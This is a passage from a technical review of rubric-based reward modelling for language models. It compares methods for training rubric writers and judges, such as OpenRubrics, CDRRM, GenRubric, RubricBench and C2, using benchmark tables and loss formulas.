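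One possible explanation for the difference is the item that RLCF's developers added to every checklist, which tells the judge to mark down excessive information. When Rezaei and colleagues added it to their human-written rubrics, the length-corrected win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.3%, while the uncorrected rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4%. The policy's score on a held-out set of human-written rubrics also fell, from 61.0 to 59.4, so a developer who looked only at rubric scores would have rejected the change.

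## Training a model to write rubrics from preference data

A language model that writes a rubric from a prompt alone has to predict what will separate good answers from bad ones. Preference data provides evidence about this, but the labels don't include reasons, and two answers usually differ in many ways. A model therefore has to read both answers and the preference label, then propose criteria that could explain the preference.

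### From a label to written criteria

One prompt in OpenRubrics asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The drafting model produced three criteria from this pair. The first restates the request, and Liu and colleagues call such criteria hard rules. The other two, which they call principles, require an answer to keep the meaning of the original while negating it and to keep its grammatical structure. Both answers satisfy the hard rule because they are negative sentences, so only the principles distinguish them.

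GPT-4.1-mini drafted the rubrics by listing the explicit requirements in the prompt, noting concrete differences between the answers, and then rewriting each difference as a general principle. The instructions ban any criterion that mentions a particular fact, name or topic. If the preferred answer correctly states that Zeus is a myth, the rubric can't mention Zeus. This makes the criteria easier to predict from a prompt, but it removes useful content. The bicarbonate rubric from Rubrics as Rewards gave the correct dose, whereas a principle in OpenRubrics could only require accuracy, so the judge would have to know the dose.

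To test the draft rubric, a model receives it along with the prompt and the two answers, and picks the better answer. If its choice differs from the label, Liu and colleagues discard the rubric. Some prompts have more than two ranked answers and a single rubric for the whole list. Using that rubric, the model must match at least half of the pairwise labels, and only the pairs it gets right stay in the dataset. Three answers make three pairs, so if the model matches two of the labels, the rubric is kept with those two pairs.

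This filter removes rubrics that contradict the label, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones helped. A useless rubric passes whenever the judge would have picked the right answer anyway. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was right on 64.9% of benchmark pairs without a rubric. Comparing its verdicts with and without each rubric would have been a stricter test. A rubric can also pass while giving the wrong reason for the preference. If an answer was preferred for its accuracy but is also more detailed, a criterion about detail recovers the label just as well.

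### Fine-tuning the writer and the judge

The finished dataset has about 35,700 prompts and 85,600 judged pairs. Liu and colleagues used it to fine-tune two copies of Qwen3, with 4 or 8 billion parameters each, and called the resulting pair Rubric-RM. One copy is the rubric writer. For a prompt $x$ and a filtered rubric $R$ made of tokens $R_1, R_2, \dots$, its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{writer}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(R_t \mid x, R_1,\dots,R_{t-1})$$

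The answers don't appear in this formula. GPT-4.1-mini had both answers and the label when it drafted the rubric, but the model trained to write rubrics has to produce the same text from the prompt alone, both during training and in use. It can learn which criteria tend to matter for a type of request, but it has no information about the mistakes in a particular pair of answers, so training favours criteria that are likely to apply to many pairs.

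The other copy is the judge, which learns to write its reasoning and a verdict when given the prompt, the rubric and both answers. Its training examples were generated with instructions to begin with the most important criterion that can be checked objectively, such as a word limit. In one test, the task was to describe a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models chose a longer answer that broke the limit, while Rubric-RM chose the one-paragraph answer.

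The table shows accuracy averaged over ten sets of preference pairs, including parts of RewardBench, RM-Bench and HelpSteer3.

| Rubric writer and judge | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B in both roles, untrained | 57.7 |
| Rubric-RM-4B | 68.4 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 70.1 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, majority vote of five judge samples | 73.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 71.3 |
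| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, no rubric | 64.9 |

Rubric-RM-8B beat the best reward model of similar size by 8.4 points and its own untrained base model by 12.4. More than half of the 12.4 points comes from two of the ten test sets, the RewardBench 2 subsets for precise instructions and for focus. The gain was 6.2 points on HelpSteer3 and 1.8 on the chat part of RM-Bench. These gains combine the effects of training the rubric writer and training the judge, so they don't measure how much the rubrics improved.

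The two commercial models that supplied the training data scored slightly higher than Rubric-RM-8B when prompted to do the same job. Rubric-RM overtook them only when it had five votes to their one. The main achievement of OpenRubrics is therefore transferring most of the larger models' ability to a pair of small open models, which are cheaper to run over a large dataset. The rubric depends only on the prompt, so a developer can also save and reuse it for every answer to that prompt.

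### A writer that reads the answers

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed how the training rubrics are made. They found that most rubrics in existing data had at least seven criteria, many of them redundant. When they deleted a few criteria at random and retrained the reward model, its validation accuracy of 95.65% fell by at most 0.42 points.

To get shorter rubrics, this method separates the analysis from the drafting. A teacher model, Qwen3-235B, first examines each of the two answers on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and must support every remark with passages from the prompt and the answer. It then compares the two analyses and writes a short rubric that explains the preference. 3,000 of these examples, selected with a filter like the one in OpenRubrics, were enough to train the rubric-writing model.

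Liu, Yan and colleagues tested the writer with an untrained judge to separate the effect of the rubrics from that of training the judge. Qwen3-8B averaged 76.4% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a writer whose training examples were made without the separate analysis, and 85.8% with CDRRM's rubrics. Training the judge as well raised the average to 87.0%. Increasing the writer's training data from 1,000 to 12,000 examples raised the average only from 85.6% to 86.0%.

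However, CDRRM's writer also receives more than Rubric-RM's does, because its training objective includes both answers along with the prompt. This affects the rubrics it writes. One test prompt asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a short paragraph, and the other is a long report that breaks off mid-sentence. The rubric prohibits ending mid-sentence and adding unrequested headers or bullet points, both of which are faults of the long answer.

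This rubric leaves the judge little to decide, because the writer has already compared the answers and written its conclusion as criteria. Some of the untrained judge's gain may therefore come from a second model's judgment of the pair rather than from a better standard. Reading the answers probably isn't enough by itself to produce the gain, because the writer trained in the same set-up but without the separate analysis added only 2.6 points.

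This kind of rubric depends on the pair of answers being compared, so different pairs for the same prompt can get different criteria. If GRPO samples 16 answers, there are 120 possible pairs and potentially 120 rubrics. Answer A could beat B on completeness, B could beat C on brevity, and C could beat A on tone, which leaves no consistent ranking to turn into rewards. Nobody can review the criteria before training, and the policy can influence them through what it writes.

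Fixed rubrics often leave out faults that are hard to foresee. A model that reads the answers before writing a rubric can include a criterion for a fault it sees, such as truncation. Its criteria can be useful for choosing between two answers, but they work more like an explanation of a verdict than a grading standard.

### Reusing criteria instead of writing new ones

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) produces a reusable rubric instead of training a model to write rubrics. It extracts criteria from a small number of preference pairs and organises them into general dimensions. Under depth, for example, a response should give concrete examples and cover common edge cases and pitfalls, and under ethical responsibility it should be open about uncertainty. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to multimodal generation. To merge the criteria from individual pairs, a language model groups them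 by level of detail and by the kind of preference they express. The merged rubric is then included in the judge's standing instructions.

With this approach, neither a new prompt nor its answers can influence the criteria, so a person can review the whole set once. But the criteria can't include anything specific to the task, a limitation they share with the generic criteria in Rubrics as Rewards.

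Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, keep a shared bank of criteria but learn which ones to use for each prompt. A language model fills the bank by proposing criteria that tell the answers in a preference pair apart. For each criterion $i$, a judge then compares two answers $a$ and $b$, and its verdict becomes a number $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25. The number gains 1 if only $a$ passes and loses 1 if only $b$ does, and a further 0.25 goes to whichever answer the judge prefers on that criterion. The overall margin is

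$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x,a,b)$$

Here $w_i$ is a weight that is the same for every prompt, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the share that a small neural network, the selector, assigns to the criterion based on the prompt. Most shares are exactly zero. Suppose the selector gives a coding question a share of 0.6 for "the code runs" and 0.4 for "the approach is explained", with weights of 3 and 1. Only answer $a$ runs, and the judge prefers it on that criterion, so $z$ is 1.25. Both explain the approach, but the judge prefers $b$'s explanation, so $z$ is −0.25. The margin is 0.6 × 3 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 2.15, so $a$ wins.

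Training adjusts the weights and the selector to reduce $\log(1+e^{-F})$ when $a$ is the preferred answer. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $F$ in place of the difference between two scores. The method therefore fits preference labels much as a scalar reward model does, except that people can read each term. The method's name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the training examples closest to it. After each round of fitting, Sun and colleagues collect the pairs that are ranked wrongly or by a narrow margin. A language model writes a plausible but worse answer for each pair, and these hard cases yield new criteria. Sun and colleagues also remove criteria that are redundant or no longer useful.

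The selector was trained on about 36,600 pairs from HelpSteer3, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. After training, it receives only the prompt and picks six criteria. On RubricBench, a test set with human-written rubrics and pairs whose surface features often mislead judges, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with the selected criteria, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself, and 83.1% with the human rubrics. The gap between the selected criteria and the human rubrics was largest on safety, where the judge scored 83.8% with the former and 92.5% with the latter.

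It is surprising that a selector based on word frequencies and a shared list of criteria matches human rubrics. The result shows that a method can learn a lot from preference data even when it sets the standard for judging answers before reading them. It doesn't show that the criteria alone are as good as the human ones, because the result also reflects the learned selection and weights.

### Training without preference labels

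Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, train a writer by reinforcement learning without preference labels. The writer first learns the format by SFT on 180,000 rubrics from RubricHub and 27,000 others that they generated. It then samples eight rubrics for each prompt. A fixed language model writes one answer to satisfy each rubric, and every rubric grades all eight answers. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that answer $i$ gets under rubric $j$, and $P_j$ is that rubric's maximum score, the main reward for rubric $i$ among $m$ valid rubrics is

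$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

Suppose there are three rubrics. An answer written to the first scores 100% under that rubric and 80% and 60% under the others, so the first rubric receives a reward of 0.8, the average. An answer written to the second, a narrow rubric, scores 100% under that rubric but only 30% and 20% under the others, so the second rubric receives 0.5. Smaller terms reward rubrics and criteria that give different answers different scores, and penalise criteria that always produce the same verdicts as another criterion in the rubric.

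The writer receives only the prompt, both in training and in use, and the answers are used only to calculate the reward. The method therefore doesn't depend on preference datasets, but agreement among rubrics from one model isn't evidence that they are right. If all eight rubrics omit the same danger, a rubric would gain nothing from the main reward by including it. The reward may also favour long rubrics, because an answer written to satisfy many criteria is more likely to satisfy another rubric's criteria. GenRubric's 8-billion-parameter model writes rubrics of about 1,250 tokens, compared with 190 for Rubric-RM-8B.

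### Trained writers against prompted models

The value of training a model to write rubrics depends on how it compares with prompting a strong model to write them. Most comparisons of the two also change the input the model receives.

| Method | What the developer trains | What shapes the criteria in training | What shapes the criteria in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | writer and judge | prompt (the teacher model also had both answers and the label) | prompt |
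| CDRRM | writer, optionally judge | prompt and both answers | prompt and both answers |
| Auto-Rubric | no model; it extracts a reusable list | labelled pairs | nothing new; the list is fixed |
| Support Vector Rubrics | selector and weights | labelled pairs for the bank, prompt for the selector | prompt |
| GenRubric | writer | prompt | prompt |

Chen and colleagues ran a broad comparison of rubric writers. Each writer worked from the prompt, and one judge, Qwen3.5-27B, applied all the rubrics. They took 700 prompts with expert-written rubrics in health, finance, law and research, and collected answers from eight models. They checked whether each writer's rubrics ranked the answers in the same order as the experts' rubrics did. The table shows some of the results.

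| Writer | Rank correlation with experts' rubrics | Pairs in the same order | Rubric length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.206 | 40.0% | 232 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 0.261 | 35.3% | 188 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 0.275 | 41.7% | 299 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.434 | 58.0% | 647 |
| GenRubric-4B | 0.427 | 59.4% | 1,199 |
| GenRubric-8B | 0.453 | 60.9% | 1,253 |

All seven prompted general models beat all five earlier models trained to write rubrics, on both rank correlation and the share of pairs put in the right order. But the general models are far larger than Rubric-RM, so this doesn't show that training is useless. The fairest comparison is between Rubric-RM-8B and prompted Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. Training raised the rank correlation but lowered the share of pairs in the right order, as it did for the 4-billion-parameter versions.

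Ties may explain why Rubric-RM gets fewer than half of the pairs right even though its ranking correlates positively with the experts'. Random ordering without ties would get half right. Rubric-RM's rubrics have roughly a dozen short, unweighted criteria, designed for a judge that weighs them while comparing two answers. When another judge only marks each criterion as met or unmet, many answers can get the same score.

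GenRubric shows that training can make a small rubric writer perform as well as a strong prompted model, although rubric length confounds this result too. Dividing rubric length by criterion length gives close to 40 criteria per rubric for GenRubric-8B and about 12 for GPT-5.2. More criteria allow finer scores and fewer ties. Asking GPT-5.2 for 40 criteria would show how much of GenRubric's advantage comes from the number of criteria. The comparison with other writers also doesn't separate the effect of label-free reinforcement learning from the effect of SFT on 207,000 examples.

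Sun and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B scored 52.0% on RubricBench with rubrics from Rubric-ARM's trained 8-billion-parameter writer, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself, and 55.2% with none. Rubric-ARM's writer had trained with a different judge, which may explain part of the lower score.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a prompted pipeline that needs no preference labels and works with any language model. The pipeline starts with example answers from a strong model and a weak one, and drafts five rubrics. For each criterion, it subtracts the share of weak-model answers that pass from the share of strong-model answers that do. If four of five strong-model answers and one of three weak-model answers meet a criterion, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The draft with the highest average difference becomes the starting rubric.

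The pipeline then adds criteria for requirements that the draft missed. It finds some of these by having a reviewer that hasn't read the rubric check for omissions in an answer written to satisfy the whole rubric. Finally, it removes criteria whose difference is below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. The difference replaces a preference label, on the assumption that the strong model's answers are better.

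Rubricon's scores agreed with expert-rubric scores 9% better than the best alternative's. The alternatives included OpenRubrics and QSRG, a rubric writer trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. All methods used the same judge, and the test answers were separate from those used to build the rubrics. When Tkachenko and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-9B policy on HealthBench, Rubricon's rubrics led to 4.5% better performance than those of the strongest alternative, another prompted method.

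These results favour prompting for writing good rubrics, but they don't isolate the effect of training. Rubricon can draw on a frontier model, example answers, repeated feedback from the judge and, where available, experts' reference answers, while OpenRubrics' released writers have 4 or 8 billion parameters and receive only the prompt. The judge in this comparison also grades each criterion without seeing the prompt. That suits Rubricon, whose criteria are written to be self-contained, but could hurt OpenRubrics, whose principles often concern qualities such as relevance, which depend on the request.

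*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, July 2026) also avoids training a rubric writer. Its system starts with an empty rubric and a single prompt, proposes one criterion at a time, and tests each on answers it generates. In the first test, it writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits the answer as little as possible so that it fails the criterion. In the second, it writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. The system keeps the criterion only if, in both tests, a judge prefers the version that meets it.

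The second test identifies unnecessary criteria. Suppose the prompt asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two reasoning steps. Removing the steps from an answer written around them leaves only "C", which looks worse. But an answer written from scratch can justify 29 in one step, since it is the only option not divisible by 3. Adding a second step doesn't improve that answer, so the criterion fails.

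An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports judging rubrics by the answers written to them. They had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to benchmark rubrics, then asked two other models which version was better. When the models read only the rubrics, they were right less than half the time in five of six tests, possibly because the longer rubric looked more thorough. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 40% of the time when it read only the rubrics and 91% of the time when it judged from answers written to each version. The poor results from reading rubrics alone also suggest a risk in training a rubric-writing model on another model's opinion of its rubrics, which is part of QSRG's reward.

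Yang and colleagues report that their system outperforms existing rubric-generation methods and leads to better trained policies. Their theoretical argument for using generated answers in place of a full training run rests on a strong assumption. Let $S$ be the set of answers that satisfy every criterion, and suppose training produces the policy $q$ that writes only answers in $S$ while staying as close as possible to the initial policy $\pi$. For any such $q$,

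$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log \pi(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the closest policy is $\pi(\cdot\mid S)$, the initial policy restricted to answers that satisfy the rubric. If training reached this policy, sampling such answers from the initial model would show exactly what training would produce. Real policies are far from this ideal. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed still missed many of its rubrics' criteria after training, so answers that satisfy a whole rubric may be a poor guide to what a policy will write after training on it.

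## What goes wrong when the rubric writer and the judge are trained separately

Xu and colleagues argue in the introduction to Rubric-ARM that training the rubric writer and the judge separately "prevents deeper integration between rubric construction and judgment" and produces a worse reward. They also object that OpenRubrics uses supervised fine-tuning on example rubrics and verdicts, which doesn't directly optimize agreement with the preference labels.

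These objections can be addressed separately. A developer can train a rubric writer to match the labels without any joint training, by rewarding it whenever a frozen judge reaches the right verdict. The complaint is easier to test when broken into specific faults that a separately trained pair could have. There are at least four, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a lease, written for the tenant, in under 100 words. Answer A has 90 words. Answer B has 160 words and reads more smoothly. Both give the correct notice period, and A is labeled as the better answer.

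### Four possible faults

The writer may learn to imitate example rubrics instead of helping the judge decide. Suppose the example rubric for the lease has seven criteria about clarity and tone and one about the word limit. A writer that gives high probability to the seven and low probability to the word limit still has a low loss, because the limit accounts for only a few of the words it has to predict. If its rubric then leaves out the limit, the judge wrongly picks B. A rubric with only the word limit would have led to the right verdict, but SFT would penalize it for differing from the example.

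Developers can fix this without changing the judge. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a rubric writer that first learns to imitate a teacher's rubrics and then trains by GRPO with a fixed judge. A valid rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge gives the preferred answer the higher score and 0 if the scores are tied or reversed.

The judge may also train on rubrics unlike those it later receives. The OpenRubrics judge trains on filtered rubrics written with knowledge of the answers and the label, but in use it receives rubrics written from the prompt alone. In the lease example, such a rubric might require plain language and the correct notice period, which both answers provide. A judge trained on rubrics that nearly always separate the answers has trained on few such ties and may report a difference that isn't there. Liu and colleagues reduce this mismatch in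 CDRRM by training the writer first and using its rubrics to build the judge's training data, though the two models still have separate objectives.

The rubric writer may also produce criteria the judge can't apply. A small judge lacks the legal knowledge to check "The summary covers every obligation a court would enforce", but it can check "The summary gives a notice period of two months" just by reading. A writer trained on example rubrics gets no signal about which criteria its judge can apply.

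A wrong verdict doesn't show which stage failed. If the judge prefers a response that breaks the word limit, the rubric may have omitted the limit, or the judge may have miscounted. A developer who wrongly blames the rubric could train the rubric writer to drop a sound criterion.

An example from Xu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether the rubric or the judge caused an error. The prompt asks for exactly two paragraphs about Nextcloud, a cloud storage service, with the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source". One answer complies and the other leaves out "open-source". Rubric-RM, the separately trained pair from OpenRubrics, chose the wrong one. Its rubric included both requirements, but its judge said the correct answer had three paragraphs. The paper's main text calls this a judging hallucination, while the example's caption says the rubric confused the judge. Rubric-RM's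 rubric had twelve criteria and Rubric-ARM's had eight, so length could have contributed. A simple test would have been to give Rubric-RM's judge the shorter rubric.

### The same judges with different rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to 1,147 pairs of answers from existing benchmarks, chosen because they are easy to misjudge. In some, the rejected answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. In others, the prompt has an unstated requirement, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for the elderly, or an answer reaches its conclusion through faulty reasoning. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria.

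Each judge then tried to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
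| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

Guessing would score 50%. Two judges did worse than that without a rubric, which is possible because the pairs were chosen to mislead. Self-written rubrics helped DeepSeek-V3.2 by 19 points but the other judges by only 2 to 7. Human rubrics then added at least 22 points for every judge. (The paper prints a gap of 27.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but its two accuracies differ by 28.3.)

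In one preference pair, the user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a figure. A better judge would not help here, because the judge applied the rubric as written.

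Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with human ones. Five prompted methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh because the annotators listed only essential requirements and an extra criterion can be reasonable. Extra criteria can still outweigh the essential ones when a judge combines them.

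More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with up to eight. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that human rubrics scale better, but additional human criteria add new information as well as computation. Comparing two human criteria with 32 model-written rubrics is more informative. A model that omits the criterion about asking for the missing interest rate from one draft will probably omit it from most of the others.

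RubricBench therefore attributes most of the error on these pairs to the rubric writer, and shows that judges can use good criteria without special training. It doesn't show that separate training caused the error. Every rubric writer in the benchmark was a prompted model, including the one listed as "OpenRubric", which uses the OpenRubrics procedure with general-purpose models instead of the trained Rubric-RM. In the self-written condition, the same model wrote the rubrics and judged with them, so separate training can't explain the poor rubrics.

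Support Vector Rubrics also provides evidence against the need for joint training. Its trained selector brought the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, close to the accuracy that judge reached with human rubrics on this benchmark, without changing the judge's weights. But the selector learned from the judge's verdicts on each criterion, so the two weren't developed in isolation.

### Good rubrics and wrong verdicts

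Even with human rubrics, the judges in RubricBench chose wrongly on 15% to 27% of pairs. Some of the labels may be debatable, but Zhang and colleagues also found plain errors. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide one, then chose B for its better explanation. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a standard about healthy hydration that wasn't in the rubric. Mismatched training could cause a judge to depart from its rubric like this, but here it happened in a judge with no rubric-specific training.

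*RubricEval* (2026) found that judges consistently struggle with criteria about an answer's format structure and about whether it keeps to an assigned persona. It suggests that rule-based programs may be better at checking format. Recent frontier models also make mistakes with explicit criteria. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a rubric required similar software tests to be combined into parameterised ones. GPT-5.4 found some parameterised tests and passed the code, even though other repetitive tests had not been combined.

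*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes four code patches that made the same effective change to a default file permission and changed nothing else. Under the same rubric, three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24, so the difference can't come from the rubric.

It also helps to compare several judges on the same pairs before attributing a property to one of them, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends. In five cases in that study, all five judges gave an answer the top rating for coherence, one level above the human label. The top level was worded as an absolute, and the judges seem to have read it differently from the human raters. A shared error like this suggests a problem with the wording or the label, although the study didn't test whether rewording the level would help.

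*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges in the Rubrics as Rewards set-up and found that changing the judge alone substantially changed the quality of the trained policy. A developer who follows RubricBench and works only on the rubrics could therefore miss a large source of error.

### A judge that can reject a rubric

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) developed a way to train judges to allow for bad rubrics. They first measured how self-generated rubrics affect a judge. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the weaker Tulu3-8B-SFT, to pick the better of two answers without a rubric. They then gave each judge a rubric sampled from its base model before this training, and recorded how the probability of the correct choice changed. The test pairs came from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the rejected answer has the more attractive style.

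Most rubrics barely changed the probability. To find out whether the judges were ignoring the rubrics or the rubrics were uninformative, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5. They kept 300 pairs that had at least one rubric rated 4 or 5 and one rated 1 or 2.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B-SFT accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
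| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| High-rated | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Low-rated | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The rubrics clearly affected the judges, and bad ones hurt about as much as good ones helped. However, GPT-5's ratings partly reflected how well each rubric distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of the difference between high-rated and low-rated rubrics comes from how they were selected.

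C2 doesn't need these ratings for training. It labels rubrics by their effect on the base model's choice. Let $m(r)$ be the model's margin in favour of the correct answer when it has rubric $r$:

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{correct}\mid r) - \log p(\text{incorrect}\mid r)$$

The margin is $m(r)$ with rubric $r$ and $m_0$ without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_0)$ and misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_0)$. A helpful rubric therefore leads to the correct choice and increases the margin.

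Suppose the model starts with a margin of −0.4, or a 40% probability of choosing correctly. A rubric that moves the margin to 0.9 raises the probability to 71% and counts as helpful. One that moves it to −1.5 lowers the probability to 18% and counts as misleading. One that moves it only to −0.1 improves the odds but still leads to the wrong choice, so it gets neither label. From 16 sampled rubrics, the method keeps the most helpful one and the most misleading one.

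Before training, Qwen3-8B chose correctly with at least one of its own rubrics and incorrectly with at least one other on 4,648 of 5,000 training pairs (93%). Tulu3-8B-SFT did so on 4,903 (98%).

DPO then trains the rubric writer, with the helpful rubric as the preferred output and the misleading one as the rejected. The writer receives the prompt and both answers but not the preference label. GRPO trains the judge, sometimes without a rubric and sometimes with a helpful or misleading one. When the judge has a rubric, it must first classify it as helpful or misleading, and it earns a reward for both a correct classification and a correct choice of answer. In use, if the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, the system discards it and runs the judge again without one.

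C2's two models train separately in the sense used here, although Kawabata and Sugawara describe the training as joint. Both learn from rubrics that the base model wrote and scored before their training began, and neither is updated on the other's later results. C2 therefore tests whether a pipeline can overcome the suspected faults while still training the two models separately.

On the full RM-Bench, Qwen3-8B reached 87.8% accuracy with C2, compared with 81.3% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. The same judge reached only 84.6% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large.

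| Rubric writer | Judge trained without rubrics (%) | C2's judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without C2's training | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| With C2's training | 83.3 | 87.8 |

Training the rubric writer added 2.0 points with the ordinary judge and 3.3 with C2's judge. The trained models may therefore work slightly better together than their separate gains suggest, even though they were trained separately. However, the 1.3-point difference could be noise.

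C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary judge. With Qwen3-8B on RewardBench, it still led by about 2 points when the ordinary judge used the same number of tokens on majority votes. The ability to reject rubrics also made C2 more robust to low-rated ones. When their share rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's score fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%.

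The gain depends heavily on the base model. Tulu3-8B-SFT improved only from 64.9% to 65.6% on RM-Bench, although rubrics from Qwen3-32B raised the same ordinary judge to 77.7%. Training the judge to reject bad rubrics doesn't make a weak writer produce good ones. When 90% of rubrics were high-rated, C2's Tulu3 judge did slightly worse than the ordinary one, possibly because it rejected useful rubrics.

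C2 shows that a substantial improvement doesn't require joint training, at least with a capable base model. Kawabata and Sugawara didn't compare C2 with Rubric-ARM, so joint training could still do better.

### Moving a trained writer to another judge

If a rubric writer and its judge have to adapt to each other, the writer's rubrics should lose much of their value with a different judge. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a writer based on Qwen3-8B and trained with a frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge. The judge's scores shaped the writer but the judge didn't change, so the two were only partly trained separately.

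The table compares its rubrics with those from prompted Qwen3-8B. The scores are average accuracies over the categories of RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. In RewardBench 2 the judge usually has to find the best of four answers, and in JudgeBench it has to identify the factually and logically correct answer.

| Judge applying the rubrics | RewardBench 2, prompted → trained writer (%) | JudgeBench, prompted → trained writer (%) |
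|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2 → 46.0 | 36.6 → 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 → 62.4 | 49.3 → 63.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.5 → 43.9 | 37.9 → 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 → 28.7 | 22.2 → 35.8 |

The Qwen3-8B judge had never trained on the writer's rubrics, yet it gained more from them than the judge used in training did. This is strong evidence against the claim that the judge must train with the writer. The smaller gains with OLMo and the mixed result with Mistral suggest that some of the benefit depends on the model family.

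The RewardBench 2 averages depend heavily on one category, "Ties", which contains prompts with several equally good answers. Qwen3-8B's score on it rose from 20.3% to 82.2%. Without Ties, Qwen3-8B still gains 14.9 points on average, down from 22.7. OLMo's gain of 3.4 points becomes a loss of about 0.9, and Mistral's loss of 1.4 becomes a gain of about 0.8. The trained rubrics therefore made almost no difference to judges from other families on the rest of RewardBench 2. Mistral's gain of 13.6 points on JudgeBench is the main evidence that the rubrics also help judges outside the Qwen family.

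The trained writer's rubrics may help weak judges because a judge that can't check a derivation can still look for a specific answer, provided the writer has worked out the right one. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, prompted Qwen3-8B wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as "Correctly uses a method to find the maximum area". The trained writer put 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144. Over 100 evaluation prompts, the share of criteria that were only a label, such as "Audience Relevance", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that stated a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

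Li and colleagues also trained writers with five small judges at once. The variant that worked best for OLMo rewarded rubrics when the judges agreed on the right answer, and it raised OLMo's JudgeBench score from 40.2% to 46.2%. With OLMo as the judge, the other two variants scored lower than the single-judge writer on both benchmarks, which contradicts their claim that every multi-judge variant consistently beats it. Training with several judges can help rubrics transfer, but not reliably.

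### Which faults have direct evidence

The best-supported problem is that the writer produces criteria the judge can't apply. *RubricEval* found types of criteria that judges handle poorly, and EvoLM's writer produced more checkable criteria after training on a judge's scores. The weak transfer to OLMo also suggests that a rubric can suit one judge better than another. EvoLM's judge was frozen, so the remedy is to train the writer on a judge's feedback, which doesn't require training both models.

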